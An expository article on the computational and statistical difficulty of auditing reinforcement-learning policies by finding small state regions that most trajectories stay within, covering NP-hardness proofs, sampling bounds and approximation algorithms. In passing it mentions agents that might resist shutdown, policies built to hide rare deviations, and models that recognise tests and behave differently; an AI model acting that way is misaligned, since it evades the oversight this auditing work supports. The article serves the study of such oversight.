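# Computational limits on finding where an AI policy's behavior concentrates

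## What it means for a policy's behavior to concentrate

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take in each state it can be in. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and reward, produces policies for robots, vehicles and software agents. A trained policy's behavior may concentrate, meaning that the agent spends nearly all of its time in a few of an enormous number of possible states. An auditor who knew those few states could test them closely and raise an alarm whenever the agent left them. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and data problems require, addresses how hard these states are to find. A modest number of test runs is enough to solve some versions of the problem, but others have no efficient solution unless a widely held assumption of the theory is false.

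### Trajectories, occupancy and regions

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. Fixing the policy removes the actions from the picture. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P′(s, a, s′) the probability that this action leads to state s′, then the agent moves from s to s′ with probability

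P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P′(s, a, s′).

Running a fixed policy in a Markov decision process produces a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. A trajectory is one run of this chain from a start state s₀ through a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, note that any Markov chain can arise in this way, so their results hold for chains in general. An auditor of several agents can also treat them as a single policy that begins by drawing one agent at random.

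Occupancy measures how often the policy visits each state. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, use a version that records the action as well:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the occupancy values sum to one. Two policies with the same occupancy can still act differently in every state that neither reaches. For runs of fixed length, a simpler quantity called the visit probability is often enough. The visit probability p(s) is the chance that a random trajectory contains the state s at least once.

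A region is any set F of states. A trajectory escapes F if at least one of its states lies outside F, and the escape probability Δ(F) is the chance that a random trajectory escapes. Captured mass is 1 − Δ(F), the share of trajectories that stay entirely inside F. The set of all states captures every trajectory but doesn't help the auditor narrow the search, and the smallest possible region, the empty set, captures none. Cohen and colleagues therefore fix a bound ρ on the escape probability and ask for the smallest region that meets it, which they call the SafeZone problem. The smallest size is written k*(ρ), or k* for short, and several regions may have that size and meet the bound.

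One of their examples is a robot arm that assembles products. An unusual run may mean a faulty product, so the operator should be alerted, but alerts every few minutes would defeat the purpose of automation. If an alarm goes off whenever the arm leaves a region with an escape probability of 0.01, it goes off on about one run in a hundred. If the region is also small, the manufacturer can test every state in it, which covers the great majority of products on a much smaller testing budget. The region is "safe" only in the sense that runs seldom leave it. An arm that damages every product in the same way would still have a small SafeZone that runs seldom leave, and someone would find the damage by inspecting the states inside it.

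Choosing the most-visited states as the region can fail because they may not contain any complete run. Cohen and colleagues warn that a company building a "lite" edition of an office program from the 90 percent most popular states might leave out the one that saves the file. In an invented example, a robot arm has 64 states and makes runs of two steps. From rest it goes to a parts tray with probability 0.6, and from there to one of 60 slots, all equally likely. With probability 0.4 it goes to a scanner instead, and then to a reject bin. The three most-visited states are rest, the tray and either the scanner or the bin. No complete run fits inside that set, while the set of rest, scanner and bin captures 40 percent of runs.

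Choosing the most-visited states does minimize a related quantity, the average number of steps per run that fall outside the region. The useless set averages 1.0 such steps, which is better than the useful set's 1.2. But finding a good SafeZone also depends on which states occur in the same run, and that can't be recovered from visit probabilities. If runs have only one step after the start, this information isn't needed, and ranking the states by probability gives an optimal SafeZone. With two steps the problem is already NP-hard, in a sense explained below.

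For the same arm, k* depends strongly on ρ. Three states suffice for ρ = 0.6. For ρ = 0.5 the smallest region has 14 states, because each additional slot adds only one percent of the runs, and for ρ = 0.1 it has 54 of the 64 states. Concentration is thus a matter of degree, and it depends on the policy as much as on the environment, since another policy for the same arm could use two slots instead of sixty.

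### Six audit questions

An auditor may want to know quite different things about concentration, and their difficulty varies a great deal.

- Is this region good? Someone proposes a set of states, and the auditor has to find its escape probability.
- What is the smallest good region? This is the SafeZone problem, with the escape bound fixed and the size unknown.
- What is the most that k states can capture? Here the inspection budget is fixed and the captured mass unknown. The question is a relative of densest-k-subgraph, the problem of choosing k vertices of a graph so that as many edges as possible lie between them.
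- Is there a region that the policy seldom leaves once it is inside? The relevant quantity is the region's expansion, the probability of leaving in one step from a typical state within it. Such a trap may hold little captured mass, since few runs may ever enter it. Nor does low expansion guarantee that runs stay: a region with a one percent chance of exit at every step keeps only about 5 percent of runs for 300 steps.
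- Can anyone prove that no such region exists? An unsuccessful search is not a proof. The auditor needs a certificate, a quickly checkable argument that covers every region of the given kind.
- Can queries find a rare deviation? The policy may behave normally except in a handful of states, and the auditor may ask what it does in states of the auditor's choosing.

### What "hard" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use this as a rough dividing line between feasible and infeasible. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example of an infeasible task, which is to find a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning a group who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try,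 and nobody knows a significantly faster method. Checking one proposed group is easy by comparison, since it contains only 44,850 pairs.

The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so "P = NP" would mean that every problem that is quick to check is also quick to solve. Whether P = NP was still an open question in December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, according to the Axios article *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

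Theorists prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. For SafeZone, Cohen and colleagues start from the clique problem on graphs in which every vertex has d neighbors. The policy takes two random steps along the edges. Suppose d is 10 and the target is a clique of five vertices. A walk that starts inside such a clique stays there with probability (4/10)² = 0.16, because four of each vertex's ten neighbors belong to the clique. Any other set of five vertices is missing at least one edge, so the probability of staying is at most 0.15. Running a fast SafeZone solver once from each vertex, with a size limit of five and ρ = 0.84, would therefore determine whether the graph has such a clique. The argument assumes that every transition probability is known. The escape probability of a proposed region is then also easy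 to compute, so SafeZone is in NP as well as NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete.

Some of the finer results in this area need assumptions other than P ≠ NP, and two of these assumptions changed status in October 2026. OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which holds that a certain constraint problem is NP-hard even to approximate. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported that the proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. That hypothesis had implied that the obvious search for a clique of k vertices among n, which takes about nᵏ steps, is essentially the best possible. Fortnow cautions in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that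 refuting the hypothesis does not refute its consequences, which are now open again. Neither result settles P versus NP, and the new 3-SAT algorithm gives no fast method for NP problems in general, so NP-hardness results mean what they did before.

A common response to NP-hardness is to accept a solution within a known factor of the optimum, though for some problems even a rough approximation is NP-hard. A method for SafeZone with approximation factor 2 on size would return at most 2k* states. Cohen and colleagues give a bi-criteria approximation, which may miss the target on two measures. Their region has slightly more than twice both the optimal size and the permitted escape probability. The strength of such a guarantee depends heavily on which quantity the factor multiplies. If the best region captures 99 percent of runs, a factor of two on escape probability still guarantees 98 percent,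 while a factor of two on captured mass guarantees only 49.5 percent.

NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no fast method is right on every input, but the inputs where it fails may be unusual. For example, deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits each vertex exactly once, is NP-complete, yet *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) notes that an algorithm can do it in expected linear time on random graphs. In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) reject median running time as a test of whether an algorithm is usually fast, because an algorithm could pass while taking exponential time on 30 percent of inputs. They adopt Leonid Levin's definition, under which slow inputs must become rarer in proportion to how slow they are. Nobody knows how to derive average-case hardness from P ≠ NP,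 and there are proofs that certain natural techniques cannot do it.

The hardness of SafeZone therefore does not rule out a method that works well on the policies people actually train. Fortnow makes the same point about P ≠ NP in general, which could hold even if solvers do well on the problems people care about. But a problem is easy on average only relative to some distribution of inputs, and it is difficult to say what that distribution is for trained policies. Average-case results are also little reassurance when someone may have built the policy to hide something, because such a policy is not a typical draw from any distribution.

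### What the auditor holds

The difficulty so far is computational, since the auditor in the clique reduction knows every transition probability and still cannot find the region quickly. An auditor can also have too little data. Shihab and colleagues construct an environment with many parallel branches and a policy that acts unusually on exactly one of them. An auditor who can only ask about one state at a time has to look into nearly all the branches to find the unusual one with high probability. A faster computer would not help, because the answers received so far do not contain the missing information. If P equaled NP, finding the smallest region would take polynomial time, but searching the branches would still take just as many questions.

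How much data the auditor can get depends on the kind of access. A log of runs is the most limited kind. The learner that Cohen and colleagues consider is given the list of states, the start state and the horizon, and otherwise receives only random trajectories. A simulator also lets the auditor start the agent in a chosen state, which matters for states that ordinary runs seldom reach. A third kind of access is querying the policy itself. Shihab and colleagues distinguish an exact query, which returns all the action probabilities in a state, from a sampled query, which returns one action drawn from them. Anyone who has the exact probabilities can draw samples from them, so a task that requires many exact queries requires at least as many sampled ones.

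With the full transition table, an auditor doesn't need to sample for some purposes. For example, the auditor can compute a region's escape probability by tracking, at each step up to the horizon, the probability that the run is in each state of the region and has not yet left it. An auditor with access to the policy's internals (the weights and activations, in a neural network) can use further methods, including formal verification, which tries to prove properties of a system mathematically. The query bounds of Shihab and colleagues apply to an auditor who sees the policy only from outside.

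In practice the table may be too large. An arm with seven joints, each resolved to 100 positions, has 10¹⁴ states. Two of the simple methods that Cohen and colleagues examine need a preparatory computation whose time grows as the horizon times the square of the number of states. This is polynomial in the number of states, but for this arm the square is 10²⁸, and a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 300 years for each step of the horizon. Their approximation algorithm is much more useful when the smallest good region is small, because its running time is polynomial in the size of that region (k*), the horizon and the desired precision, and does not depend on the total number of states. If a policy spreads its runs evenly over a large part of its state space, even the smallest good region is too large to list.

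## Checking a proposed region by sampling

Estimating the escape probability of a proposed region takes little computation. The auditor runs the policy m times and records the share of runs that escape. Each step of a run needs one lookup, so the amount of computation depends almost entirely on how large m has to be.

### One region, fixed in advance

Let a run count as 1 if it escapes the region F and as 0 if it doesn't. The average over m runs, written Δ̂(F), is an estimate of the escape probability Δ(F). Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average can be far off. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use it in this form, for m independent values between 0 and 1:

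Pr( |Δ̂(F) − Δ(F)| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²).

If the auditor accepts a probability λ of a bad estimate, setting the right-hand side equal to λ and solving for m gives

m = (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/λ).

For ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, the first factor is 1,250 and the second about 5.3, so about 6,600 runs are enough. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the same number of runs is enough for a robot arm with 64 states and for one with 10¹⁴. Increasing confidence by lowering λ from one in a hundred to one in a million less than triples the number of runs, whereas doubling the precision by halving ε quadruples it.

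Even this figure is higher than necessary. In statistical model checking, which estimates properties of a system from random runs, the same formula is called the Okamoto bound. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) advises against using it. For ε = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, the bound requires 18,445 runs, while the Clopper-Pearson interval requires at most 9,701. That interval contains every escape probability under which the observed count would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low. It is especially useful for good regions, where escapes are rare. If none of 6,600 runs escapes, the interval's upper limit at 99 percent confidence is 0.08 percent, compared with 2 percent from Hoeffding's inequality.

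The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is a poor choice because it shrinks to a single point when no run escapes. Suppose the true escape probability is one in a thousand and the auditor makes 500 runs. With probability 0.61, no run escapes, and the interval contains only zero and misses the true value. Budde and colleagues measured a similarly large failure on a chain with a rare but very large reward, where nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 39 percent of the time.

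The guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality also depends on the auditor choosing the region before making the runs. Otherwise, an auditor could make 6,600 runs, take every state that occurs in them as the region, and find that no recorded run escapes. But if nearly every run visits some state that no other run visits, the true escape probability is close to one. Testing the region on fresh runs avoids this problem.

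A similar error arises when the auditor keeps adding runs until the interval looks good. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found this error in most earlier work on estimating the best achievable probability of reaching a goal. With some common intervals, an experimenter who keeps sampling is certain to reach a point where the interval excludes the true value, and could choose to stop there. A simple repair is to divide λ among the checks, for example λ/2 for the first, λ/4 for the second and so on. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, the tenth check then requires about 15,300 runs. Kueffner and colleagues instead recommend confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Their implementation needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

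The check also depends on the fixed horizon, because over unlimited time no number of runs would settle the question without further assumptions. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin that has so far shown only tails. The probability of ever seeing heads is zero if heads is impossible, and one if each toss has any chance of heads, however small. Similarly, if no run has left the region, the agent might stay there forever or be certain to leave eventually. A horizon of H steps removes this problem, because a very small exit probability per step changes the result very little.

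### All small regions at once

An auditor who is still looking for a region would like one batch of runs that serves for every candidate. The tool for this is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several estimates is bad is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of being bad. For N regions, that sum is at most 2N · exp(−2mε²). A region of at most k states can be written as a list of k states with repeats allowed, so N is at most |S|ᵏ, where |S| is the number of states. Solving for m again gives

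m = (k · ln|S| + ln(2/λ)) / (2ε²).

With a million states, regions of up to 100 states, ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the numerator is 1,381.6 + 5.3 and the denominator is 0.005, which gives about 277,000 runs. (Counting sets instead of lists lowers this to about 205,000.) The number of runs depends on the number of states only through its logarithm, so 10¹⁴ states would still require only about 646,000.

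So with 99 percent confidence, one batch of runs estimates the escape probabilities of about 10⁴⁴² regions, all to within 0.05. The auditor could then choose the region with the lowest estimate. Its true escape probability is at most 2ε above the best possible, since its own estimate may be ε too low and the best region's ε too high. In the example, the chosen region may therefore capture up to ten percentage points less mass than the best one. The guarantee is useless if the best region of 100 states captures less than 10 percent of runs, because the chosen region might then capture nothing. Reducing the maximum loss to two points would take about 6.9 million runs, which is feasible for a fast simulator.

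The data are therefore enough to identify a nearly best region, but the auditor still has to find it among 10⁴⁴² candidates. Dropping states that never occur in the runs helps only a little, because even if just 1,000 states remained, there would be more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 of them. The remaining problem, choosing k states that contain as many of the recorded runs as possible, is purely computational.

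### A hub and ten routes

Ranking states by visit probability would avoid this search, but the top-ranked states may contain no complete run, as with the robot arm. Under another policy, half of all runs pass through one hub and then finish in one of 100 equally likely endings. The other half follow one of ten equally likely fixed routes, each with two states of its own. The auditor may choose two states in addition to the start state.

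The hub has a visit probability of 0.5, each route state 0.05 and each ending 0.005. The ranking therefore selects the hub and one route state. This pair captures no runs because it contains neither an ending nor a complete route. The hub with one ending would capture 0.5 percent of runs. The two states of a single route capture 5 percent, the most any pair can capture.

A larger budget does not necessarily help. Suppose a very few runs leave each route after its first state, so that first states are slightly more popular than second ones. With a budget of eleven states, the ranking selects the hub and the ten first states, which capture nothing. Choosing five complete routes instead would capture almost 25 percent. The ranking catches up only at 21 states, when it includes all ten routes.

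Cohen and colleagues observed the same failure in a simulation. Their agent crosses a 30-by-30 grid to reach a goal, and one move in ten drifts downward. Under a policy that goes right first and then up, greedily choosing 60 squares by visit probability gave a disconnected set that captured no runs. But under another policy, which returns to the middle row before going right, the greedy method and the other two methods they compared each captured more than 85 percent of runs with 14 percent of the squares.

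### Three simple methods and their bad cases

Cohen and colleagues prove guarantees for three simple ways to build a region, comparing each result with an optimal SafeZone F* for the bound ρ. To get the full guarantee for the first two, the auditor has to know or guess k*, the size of F*.

The visit-threshold method keeps every state whose visit probability is at least ρ/k*. A run can escape the resulting region either by leaving F*, which has probability at most ρ, or by staying inside F* and visiting a state below the threshold. F* contains at most k* such states, each with a visit probability below ρ/k*, so the second case adds at most another ρ. The escape probability is therefore at most 2ρ.

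The size of the region is a bigger problem. Cohen and colleagues bound it by k*H/ρ, but a closer count gives k*(H + 1). Only runs that escape F* visit states outside it, and each visits at most H of them. The visit probabilities of all outside states therefore add up to at most ρH, so at most k*H of these states can reach the threshold. The chain they offer as a worst case that matches their bound is not valid, because its first-step probabilities add up to 2(1 − ρ), which is more than one whenever ρ is below one half. A corrected version has k* side corridors, each H states long and entered with probability ρ/k*. Every corridor state just reaches the threshold, so the method returns all k*(H + 1) states.

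**Union of sampled runs.** The auditor makes (k*/ρ) · ln(k*/0.005) runs and keeps every state that occurs in them. With high probability the sample includes all the states of F* that a threshold would have kept, so the escape probability is again at most 2ρ. But about a fraction ρ of the sampled runs escape F*, and each of these can add H useless states, so the region can grow to the order of k*H · ln k* states. This happens when the escaping runs spread over so many separate corridors that hardly any two sampled runs share one, and each adds a full corridor to the region.

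The stepwise greedy method suits layered chains, in which each state can occur at only one step. At every step, it takes the fewest states that together hold at least 1 − ρ of the runs. F* must also hold that share at every step, so the greedy region is never larger than F*. However, a different fraction ρ of the runs may escape at each step, and the total may be as high as ρH. This can happen when two states at each step are equally popular, but the first lies on the paths that most runs use and the second belongs to a small separate group of runs. If the method picks the second every time, runs on the main paths have a new chance to escape at every step. For chains without layers, the size guarantee weakens to Hk*.

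The table gives the guarantees for k* = 100, H = 300 and ρ = 0.001, with the closer count for the visit threshold.

| Method | Escape probability | Size | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit threshold | 2ρ | k*(H + 1) | 0.2%, up to 30,100 states |
| Union of sampled runs | 2ρ | order of k*H ln k* | 0.2%, up to about 297,000 states on average |
| Greedy at each step (layered) | ρH | k* | 30%, up to 100 states |

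The greedy method guarantees nothing once ρ reaches 1/H, which is one third of a percent here. The first two guarantees become useless when their size limit exceeds the number of states the policy visits. Each method thus limits one of the two quantities but may lose a factor of at least the horizon on the other. The factor-two algorithm of Cohen and colleagues avoids this loss.

### When test runs differ from deployment

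All these guarantees apply to the distribution from which the auditor drew the runs. Deployment may produce a different one, for instance because the parts on the assembly line have changed or someone has updated the policy. According to Krakovna et al. (2024), a core question in AI alignment is whether an agent known to be safe in one setting is also safe in a similar one. They study this question for agents that might resist shutdown, but an auditor who measures escape probabilities faces it too.

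The standard measure of the difference is the total variation distance. *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance* (2024) describes it as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to a single event. "The run escapes F" is such an event, so

|Δ_deployment(F) − Δ_test(F)| ≤ TV,

where TV is the distance between the distributions of whole runs. With probability at least 1 − λ, the estimate is then within ε + TV of the escape probability in deployment. If the auditor measures 1 percent with ε = 0.02 and the distance is 0.10, escapes in deployment could be as frequent as 13 percent. More test runs reduce ε but leave the other term as it was. On the other hand, the bound covers every region at once, including one that the auditor found by searching the data.

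Small differences at each step add up over a run. If the next-state probabilities in every state differ by at most η in total variation, one can run the two chains together so that they separate with probability at most η per step. The distance between whole runs of H steps is then at most 1 − (1 − η)ᴴ. For 300 steps, this bound is 26 percent with η = 0.001 and 95 percent with η = 0.01. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (2016) shows that any fixed difference can make the distance approach one as runs get longer. Its two chains produce a certain symbol at slightly different rates, so over a long enough run one can almost always tell which chain it came from by counting that symbol.

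The bound can also be far too loose. If the two chains differ only in states outside F, the escape probability of F is the same in both, whatever the total variation distance. An auditor who knows where the changes are should first check whether they affect any state in F.

When both chains are known, the auditor can approximate the distance to any chosen relative error in polynomial time, using the algorithm in *On Deterministically Approximating Total Variation Distance* (Feng, Liu and Liu, 2023). The paper also expresses the distance as the average of max(1 − R, 0) over runs from one chain, where R is the run's probability under the other chain divided by its probability under the first. If a policy update leaves the environment unchanged and the runs record actions, the unknown environment probabilities cancel in R, leaving only the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities. Since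 max(1 − R, 0) lies between 0 and 1, about 6,600 runs are again enough to estimate the distance within 0.02, by Hoeffding's inequality.

When the environment has changed in unknown ways, no such calculation is possible, and the auditor can only try to make the test runs resemble deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured how much this matters for language models by replaying past user conversations with a new model before its release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the study covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations, and for one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they saw any real usage. Among the kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the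 change 92 percent of the time. A set of deliberately challenging prompts did so 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Artificial tests are difficult partly because models may recognize them and behave differently. Real conversations are private, and OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally have no access to them. Such an evaluator can make ε as small as the budget allows but usually cannot measure the total variation distance.

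## Finding a small region that holds most trajectories

One batch of runs is enough to estimate the escape probability of every small region, but nobody can check 10⁴⁴² regions one by one. Finding the smallest region that meets an escape bound is NP-hard, even for an auditor who knows the whole chain and even if each run has only two steps. But several fast methods find a region with at most about twice the optimal size and at most about twice the permitted escape probability. Some exceed only one of the two targets.

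### The clique reduction in full

Cohen and colleagues start from a graph in which every vertex has d neighbors. Deciding whether k of its vertices form a clique is NP-hard. The vertices become the states of a chain, and the agent moves to each neighbor with probability 1/d. It starts at a vertex v and takes two steps, so it has d² possible routes, all equally likely. The escape bound is

ρ = 1 − ((k − 1)/d)²,

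so a region meets the bound if it contains at least (k − 1)² of the d² routes.

Suppose v belongs to a clique F of k vertices. The agent can stay in F in k − 1 ways on the first step and k − 1 ways on the second, since it may return to v. F therefore contains exactly (k − 1)² routes and meets the bound.

Suppose the graph has no clique of k vertices, and let F be any region of k vertices that includes v. Then F contains two vertices a and b that are not neighbors. If v is one of them, at most k − 2 first steps stay in F, which leaves at most (k − 2)(k − 1) routes. If v is neither of them, the routes v–a–b and v–b–a don't exist, which leaves at most (k − 1)² − 2. In both cases F fails to meet the bound. No smaller region meets it either, because adding states to a region never raises its escape probability.

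A SafeZone solver limited to k states therefore succeeds from v exactly when v lies in a clique of k vertices, so running it once from each vertex determines whether the graph contains such a clique.

In the earlier example with d = 10 and k = 5, the escape bound is 0.84, much higher than an auditor would accept. A small change to the chain shows that the problem is just as hard for low bounds. With probability 1 − p, the agent's first step now leads to a new state z, where it stays. Otherwise, the first step leads to a random neighbor of v. Any good region must then include z, and finding the rest of the region still requires solving the clique problem. The escape bound shrinks to 0.84p, so p = 0.0119 gives a bound of 1 percent.

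The reduction does not rule out approximate answers. The best and second-best regions may differ by only two out of d² routes, which is two in a million for d = 1,000. A solver allowed a slightly higher escape probability could return either one.

### Chains for which the exact problem is easy

Researchers in model checking, the mathematical verification of systems, study a closely related problem: finding the smallest set of states that keeps the probability of reaching a goal above a given level. If each state can occur at only one step of a run, we can add a goal state that every final state leads to. The captured mass is then the probability of reaching that goal without leaving the set. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, proved that the problem is NP-complete even for chains that never return to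 an earlier state. Their proof is also a reduction from the clique problem. It turns a graph into a chain that moves from a start state to a vertex, then to one of that vertex's edges, and possibly on to the goal.

The problem becomes easy if the chain is a tree, so that only one path leads to each state. Funke and colleagues work upward from the ends of the branches. For each state and each number j, they record the most probability that j states at or below that state can preserve. The 64-state robot arm has such a chain. In the branch through the parts tray, 11 states (the tray and ten slots) preserve 10 percent of all runs. The scanner and the reject bin preserve another 40 percent. Adding the rest state gives the region of 14 states that captures half the runs.

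The problem can still be hard on chains that resemble trees. *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* (2021) proves that it stays NP-hard on chains that can be cut into small blocks arranged along a path. So a policy for a mostly sequential task, such as controlling an assembly arm with a few alternatives at each stage, is not necessarily an easy case.

### Adding one run at a time

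Cohen and colleagues' algorithm, Finding SafeZone, builds its region from sampled runs. The more new states a run would add to the region, the less likely the algorithm is to include it, whereas the union of sampled runs includes every run.

1. Start with a region F that contains only the start state.
2. Make a run and count its new states, meaning those that are not yet in F. If there are none, make another run.
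3. If the run has n new states, accept it with probability 1/n. Accepting a run means adding all its states to F.
4. After each addition, estimate the escape probability of F from fresh runs. Stop if the estimate is at most 2ρ + ε, where ε is the estimate's margin of error, and otherwise return to step 2.

A run with n new states thus adds one state on average, whatever its length. This makes a large difference on the kind of chain that defeats the union of sampled runs. Suppose a run has 300 steps. With probability 0.999 it goes to one of 99 equally likely states and stays there, and otherwise it enters one of a vast number of corridors, each 300 states long. For ρ = 0.001, the best region consists of the start state and the 99 common states. The union of sampled runs has about 297,000 states on average. Finding SafeZone needs about 513 runs to collect the 99 common states, and on average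 only half a run among these enters a corridor. Since it accepts a corridor with probability 1/300, the region contains half a corridor state on average, for an expected size of 100.5. (This assumes that the auditor can compute the escape probability exactly and so knows when to stop.)

### Why the region at most doubles

The proof compares F with an optimal region F*, which has k* states and an escape probability of at most ρ. The algorithm doesn't know F*, but the proof can still classify each state the algorithm adds as good if it belongs to F* and bad otherwise.

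Only runs that escape F* can add bad states. These runs make up at most a fraction ρ of all runs, and each adds at most one bad state on average. The expected number of bad states per sampled run is therefore at most ρ.

While the algorithm continues, a fraction of more than 2ρ of runs escape F. At most ρ escape F*, so at least ρ escape F but stay inside F*. Those runs add only good states, one each on average, so a sampled run adds at least ρ good states in expectation.

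The expected number of bad additions therefore never exceeds the expected number of good ones. Since F* has only k* states to add, the expected final size is at most 2k*. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the final escape probability is at most 2ρ + 2ε.

The proof uses only the set of states in each run, so the runs don't have to come from a Markov chain. The guarantee therefore also holds if an auditor groups states under coarse labels, such as "editing a file", and the next label depends on more than the current one.

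The factor of two comes from the stopping rule, which an auditor can change. If the algorithm stops at an escape probability of cρ instead of 2ρ, the ratio of good additions to bad ones is at least c − 1, and the expected size is at most k* · c/(c − 1). Stopping at 3ρ lowers the size bound to 1.5k*, while stopping at 1.5ρ raises it to 3k*.

On some chains, the region found is nearly twice the size of the best one on average. Suppose that ρ = 0.01 and that an agent idles in its start state in 97.9 percent of runs. In another 1.1 percent it carries out a weekly routine with 100 other states, and in the last 1 percent it carries out one of 1,000 rare routines, each with its own 100 states. The best region consists of the start state and the weekly routine, 101 states in all. Finding SafeZone begins with an escape probability of 2.1 percent, just above the stopping point. With probability 0.52,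 the next run it accepts is the weekly routine, and it then stops. Otherwise it adds the 100 states of a rare routine, which barely reduce the escape probability, and has to try again. The expected size of its region is about 190 states.

The same example shows why it helps to repeat the algorithm, since about half of all attempts return exactly the best region. Cohen and colleagues run the algorithm a number of times proportional to 1/δ and keep the smallest region. With probability at least 0.99, this region contains at most (2 + δ)k* states and has an escape probability of at most 2ρ + 2ε. For δ = 1/3, each attempt has at least about a one-in-seven chance of staying within that size. They suggest about 34 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is at most about half a percent.

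The guarantee is vacuous if 2ρ + 2ε reaches one, which happens for any region that captures half the runs or less. It is also of little use if k* is more than half the number of states the policy visits, because the auditor could then simply take all of those states.

### The number of runs

The algorithm uses runs to find states to add and to decide when to stop. While it is searching, at least a fraction 2ρ of runs escape F, and it accepts each of these with probability at least 1/H. Each addition therefore takes at most H/(2ρ) runs on average. The expected number of additions is at most 2k*, so the search takes at most Hk*/ρ runs on average. For k* = 100, H = 300 and ρ = 0.01, this bound is 3 million runs.

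Deciding when to stop can take many more runs. Hoeffding's inequality again gives the number of runs for each estimate, and the auditor has to allow a smaller probability of error at each new check. With ε = 0.005 and a total error probability of about 1 percent, the first check takes about 111,000 runs and the 200th about 323,000. An attempt that makes 200 additions uses about 57 million runs for its checks, which is feasible for a fast simulator but not for a physical robot arm. An auditor who has the transition table can skip these runs by computing each escape probability exactly.

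For the repeated algorithm, Cohen and colleagues give the total number of runs as

O( (k*/(δ²ε²)) · ln(k*/δ) + Hk*/(ρδ²) ),

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". The total number of states does not appear. The algorithm only has to store its current region, and looking up whether a state belongs to it takes about the same time for 10¹⁴ possible states as for 900. The running time is larger than the number of runs by a factor of H, since the algorithm has to read every run.

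Some dependence on k* is unavoidable. Suppose the policy picks one of k* − 1 states uniformly at random and stays there. An auditor who only sees runs can't identify any of these states until a run reaches it, so finding nearly all of them takes at least about k* runs. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect their bound's dependence on k* to be close to the best possible.

### The same trade-off from linear programming

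A linear program minimizes a sum subject to linear inequalities, and computers can solve one in polynomial time. Rounding its fractional solution to a yes-or-no answer is a standard technique. Cohen and colleagues don't use this technique, but it applies to a batch of recorded runs in a few lines and leads to the same trade-off.

Give each state s a value x(s) between 0 and 1, which one can read as the degree to which the region includes it. Give each run τ a value y(τ) that is no larger than the value of any state in the run. Then minimize the sum of all x(s) under the condition that y(τ) averages at least 1 − ρ over the runs. Setting x(s) to 1 inside the best region and to 0 outside it is one permitted solution, with a sum of k*. The minimum is therefore at most k*. (Here k* and ρ refer to the recorded runs, which differ from the policy itself by the sampling error.)

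To get an actual region, choose a threshold θ between 0 and 1 and keep every state with x(s) ≥ θ. Each of these uses up at least θ of a sum that is at most k*, so there are at most k*/θ of them. A run escapes only if one of its states has a value below θ, and then 1 − y(τ) is more than 1 − θ. Since 1 − y(τ) averages at most ρ, this can happen for at most a fraction ρ/(1 − θ) of the runs. The guarantee is thus

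size ≤ k*/θ and escape probability ≤ ρ/(1 − θ).

Setting θ = 1/2 allows 2k* states and an escape probability of 2ρ. Other thresholds give the same pairs of bounds as other stopping points in Finding SafeZone. For example, θ = 2/3 allows 1.5k* states and an escape probability of 3ρ.

Trying every threshold gives a better result than fixing one in advance. If θ is a random number between 0 and 1, the region contains state s with probability x(s), so its average size is at most k*. It contains run τ with probability y(τ), if y(τ) is as large as the constraints allow, so its average escape probability is at most ρ. The average of

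|F|/k* + Δ(F)/ρ

is therefore at most 2, and at least one threshold gives a region for which this sum is at most 2. Such a region may have up to twice the optimal size or up to twice the permitted escape probability, but it can't exceed both targets. Finding SafeZone may exceed both at once.

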